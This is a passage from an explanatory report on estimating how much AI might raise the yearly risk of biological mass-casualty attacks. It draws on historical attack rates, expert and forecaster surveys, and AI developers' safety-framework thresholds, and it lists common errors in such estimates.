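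More than one explanation can be true at once, a possibility the three separate worlds leave out. Two attempts in 35 years is about 0.057 a year. If each had a 5% chance of producing a working weapon and an even chance of escaping the authorities, there would be 0.0014 attacks a year, or one every 700 years. If AI had its full effect and made a working weapon ten times as likely, the rate would rise to 0.014 a year, which is still lower than the rate with AI in any of the three worlds. Reporting only the tenfold increase would make this case look as bad as the capability world.

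The results also depend on which factor AI changes. If AI only made plotters ten times as likely to escape the authorities, the rate would rise to 0.10 in the defence world and to 0.02 in the other two. If AI only increased the number of attempts tenfold, the rate would be 0.10 in all three, because the attempt rate has no maximum. The reason attacks have been rare therefore matters less if AI mainly makes more people try.

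The rate of 0.047 is an average across three worlds, with 0.02 in each of the defence and motive worlds and 0.10 in the capability world, so it hides how far apart the rates are. With AI, the worlds no longer all predict the same record, so further years without an attack would be evidence for the defence and motive worlds. But it would take almost nine such years to halve the odds in favour of the capability world.

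### An estimate from before chatbots

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) estimates, mainly from the historical record, how likely biological weapons are to cause human extinction, but its method also implies a rate for smaller attacks. The paper cites a count of 42 bioterrorism incidents from 1972 to 2014 and assumes one attack a year. It then uses a power law in which attacks become about three times rarer with each tenfold increase in deaths, so an attack that kills 1,000 people would be about 30 times rarer than one that kills a single person. Taken literally, this implies a mass-casualty attack about once every 30 years, or a chance of about 3% a year.

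That estimate is probably much too high. The count includes hoaxes, threats and attacks that hurt nobody, and only one of the 42 incidents, the anthrax letters, killed anyone. One deadly attack in 42 years, divided by 30, gives less than 0.1% a year. The curve is also far flatter than the one Clauset and Woodard fitted to terrorism in general, in which attacks become 25 times rarer with each tenfold increase in deaths. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite Aum's attacks as an example of more than 1,000 casualties, which is true only if casualties include the injured.

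Their estimates of extinction risk vary even more. An informal survey at a 2008 conference gave a 2% chance of extinction from an engineered pandemic by 2100, or about 0.02% a year. A model based on the risks of laboratory research gave between 1.6 and 80 in 100 million a year. The highest annual figure is more than 10,000 times the lowest. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call their results initial guesses and use them only for order-of-magnitude comparisons.

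They also write that non-state actors had so far lacked the capability for a catastrophic attack, and that models based on past data leave out the main source of future risk, which is technology that makes advanced weapons easier to build. If they are right about capability, past attacks were rare because of the factor that AI could change most.

### What experts expect

Since 2025, most estimates of AI's effect have come from surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 of the best general forecasters on how likely a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people would be in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments.

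In another scenario, AI enabled half of non-experts to make a living flu virus, and the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. With safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders, the estimate fell back to 0.4%, which removed about nine tenths of the added risk. The fall is from 1.25%, not from the 1.5% that appears shortly before the 0.4% in the abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The experts also assumed that developers had to keep leading models closed, a condition that is hard to meet given the spread of open-weight models.

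Most of the experts thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but the researchers found that an OpenAI model had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the median forecast for 2028 should then have been 1.5%, but a later survey again found a median of 0.3%. Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 77 specialists and forecasters for that survey, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, before the results of the Active Site trial were known. The panel was different and the question slightly broader, since it also covered outbreaks that cost $1 trillion. Still, the experts in the first survey may have been imagining an AI that could do much more than pass a test.

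The middle half of the answers in the later survey ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. After the trial found little benefit from AI, the median fell only to 0.2%. Of the 65 people who answered again, 30 kept the same forecast and nine raised it.

Parry and colleagues also asked the panel to estimate the risk if a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. The median estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so it only about doubled in response to a fivefold difference in success rate. The question covered accidental outbreaks as well as attacks, so this doesn't necessarily mean that laboratory skill is a minor obstacle. If accidents made up 0.2 points of the original 0.3% and attacks the other 0.1, making attacks five times as likely while accidents stayed the same would raise the total to 0.7%. Medians don't divide this neatly, but the answers are compatible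 with a fivefold rise in the risk of attack.

Righetti leaves out accidents and organised groups. In the scenario where AI gives strong help with laboratory work and planning, the number of people able to make a virus without being stopped rises about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly risk of an epidemic rises sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.05%, because most of the newly capable people have less training, and Righetti assumes that they are less likely to try than people with doctorates in laboratory biology.

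The sevenfold figure also depends on Righetti's assumption that easier weapons double the share of less-trained people who try, which has very little evidence behind it. Without that assumption, the risk would rise only about fourfold on the report's central figures.

Eleven reviewers, six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records, put the risk at 0.1% before AI and 0.6% in the same scenario. They had read a draft of Righetti's reasoning, which may have influenced them. Righetti also used the Forecasting Research Institute survey as evidence for several inputs, so the agreement between these sources is weaker support than it looks.

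| Source | Event | Yearly risk without the AI advance | Yearly risk with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | Human-caused epidemic, over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 1.5% if AI matches top virologists; 1.25% if half of non-experts can make a flu virus, or 0.4% with safeguards |
| Parry and colleagues | Human-caused outbreak, at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 0.3% | 0.7% if AI makes novices five times as successful |
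| Righetti | Epidemic started by a lone attacker or very small group, at least 10,000 deaths | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) |
| Righetti's reviewers | The same | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |

None of these estimates covers chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. The history of attacks can't show which estimate is right, because the chance of 35 years without such an epidemic would be 90% at an annual risk of 0.3% and 97% at 0.1%.

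It also matters whether an estimate is a median or an average. Righetti's range for the AI scenario extends much further above the central figure of 1.05% than below it. If the uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution, which is lopsided in this way, the average risk is about 2.6%, more than twice the central figure. Someone deciding how much to spend on prevention would usually want the average, because it gives due weight to the worst possibilities.

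### Baselines that nobody can check

Forecasters can check an estimate of cyberattacks against thousands of reported breaches. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* argues that no comparable record exists for sophisticated biological attacks. Careful interviews can make experts' guesses more consistent and put ranges on them, but there are no outcomes to check them against. For this reason, the paper offers a provisional common threshold for cyberattacks but declines to give one for biology.

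They do describe a possible biological threshold, which a model would meet if it at least doubled an attacker's estimated chance of success at the 90th percentile of simulated scenarios. The gain would have to come at the stages that now hold attackers back, since more help with easily available information would change little. They found no published study with the numbers this threshold would require.

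Their model also allows for alternative routes. An attacker with several ways to complete a stage is more likely to succeed than one with only a single way. If three independent routes each have a 10% chance of success, at least one works 27% of the time. A model that treated the stage as a single 10% step would understate the risk. AI might also help an attacker find another route when the first one fails.

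Carpenter and colleagues suggest another way to assess events that have never happened. One team would write detailed scenarios, and insurance specialists would independently estimate the probability and cost of each. The US government already asks insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical terrorist attacks. Such scenarios could help an assessor notice dangers that aren't in the historical record, and writing out every step may also show that one is implausible. But the probabilities would still be judgements, and a vivid story can make an event seem more likely than it is.

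Some parts of an estimate can be tested. Parry and colleagues found that the 15 people who had best predicted the laboratory trial gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18% before seeing the results and 0.10% afterwards. This slightly favours the lower estimates, though skill at predicting how students do in a laboratory may not carry over to predicting terrorism.

### Baselines in AI companies' safety frameworks

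AI developers publish safety frameworks, which describe the capabilities that would lead them to add safeguards to a model. The baseline in these documents is usually what people could do without the model, not a rate of attacks.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" level for biological and chemical capabilities if it gives novices meaningful help to create known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, according to the wording quoted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", and Anthropic's framework calls for a compelling argument that a model does not significantly raise the likelihood of catastrophic harm by individuals or small teams. Because the Google DeepMind and Anthropic definitions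 concern harm and likelihood, applying them strictly would require an estimate of how often people attack.

A fixed date prevents the baseline from rising with every new model. Suppose ten models in a row each make a working weapon 26% more likely than the one before. Together, they make the weapon ten times as likely to work. A company that compared each model only with what was already on the market might never see a large increase. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* notes that OpenAI also considers "marginal risk", which depends on what other developers do, so the same company can use both kinds of comparison.

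A 2021 baseline is hard to use in an experiment because nobody can give volunteers the internet of 2021. The comparison group in the Active Site trial had the internet of 2025. The baseline may also change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was revising the framework that sets it in August, after a model came close to the critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI has a separate document for Californian and European legal requirements, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers CBRN risks.

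Companies have mostly avoided the problem by acting before they were sure. Anthropic provisionally treated Claude Opus 4 as past its lower biological and chemical threshold in May 2025. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 had reached the High level, but treated the model as if it had. A company can add safeguards as a precaution without estimating the baseline precisely, but it would need a much better estimate to justify removing them.

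### Common errors

Multiplying a base rate by a single uplift figure can give a wrong estimate of AI's effect. If the base rate is the observed number of mass-casualty attacks, which is zero, the result is zero whatever AI can do. With a baseline of 0.01, a tenfold uplift gives 0.10, which is correct only in the capability world, where attacks have been rare because attackers lacked capability. The uplift figure may also measure something other than the likelihood of an attack. In Anthropic's trials with Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, AI raised people's scores for written plans by factors of 1.82 and 1.97, but someone whose plan scores nearly twice as high is not necessarily twice as likely to carry it out.

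Treating the factors as independent can make an estimate too low. Righetti starts from about 2,000 expected deaths a year. If 10% of people with science degrees could make a virus, the figure would stay below 10,000. If instead one in a million capable people tried each year, it would stay below 33,000. Both changes together would raise it above 100,000, far more than the two separate increases combined. They could well occur together, because more people may attempt attacks if weapons are easier to make.

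The same error can also make an estimate too high if the groups that most want to kill thousands are the least competent, as Rosenau's argument about cults implies. If AI gave those groups the expertise they lack, the risk would rise by more than the change in the averages suggests.

A third error is to count a defence twice. A baseline drawn from the past already reflects the work of the police, so an assessor who halves it because the police stop half of all plots counts their work twice. An assessor can make the same mistake with controls on materials. If the controls stopped a group from building a weapon, the assessor might put the failure down to a lack of ability and then subtract more for the controls. With AI, the assessor needs to know whether a trial used the safeguards that ordinary users face. The Active Site trial ran without the filters on hazardous questions, so it makes sense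 to reduce its result to allow for them. The result of a trial run with the filters on would already include their effect.
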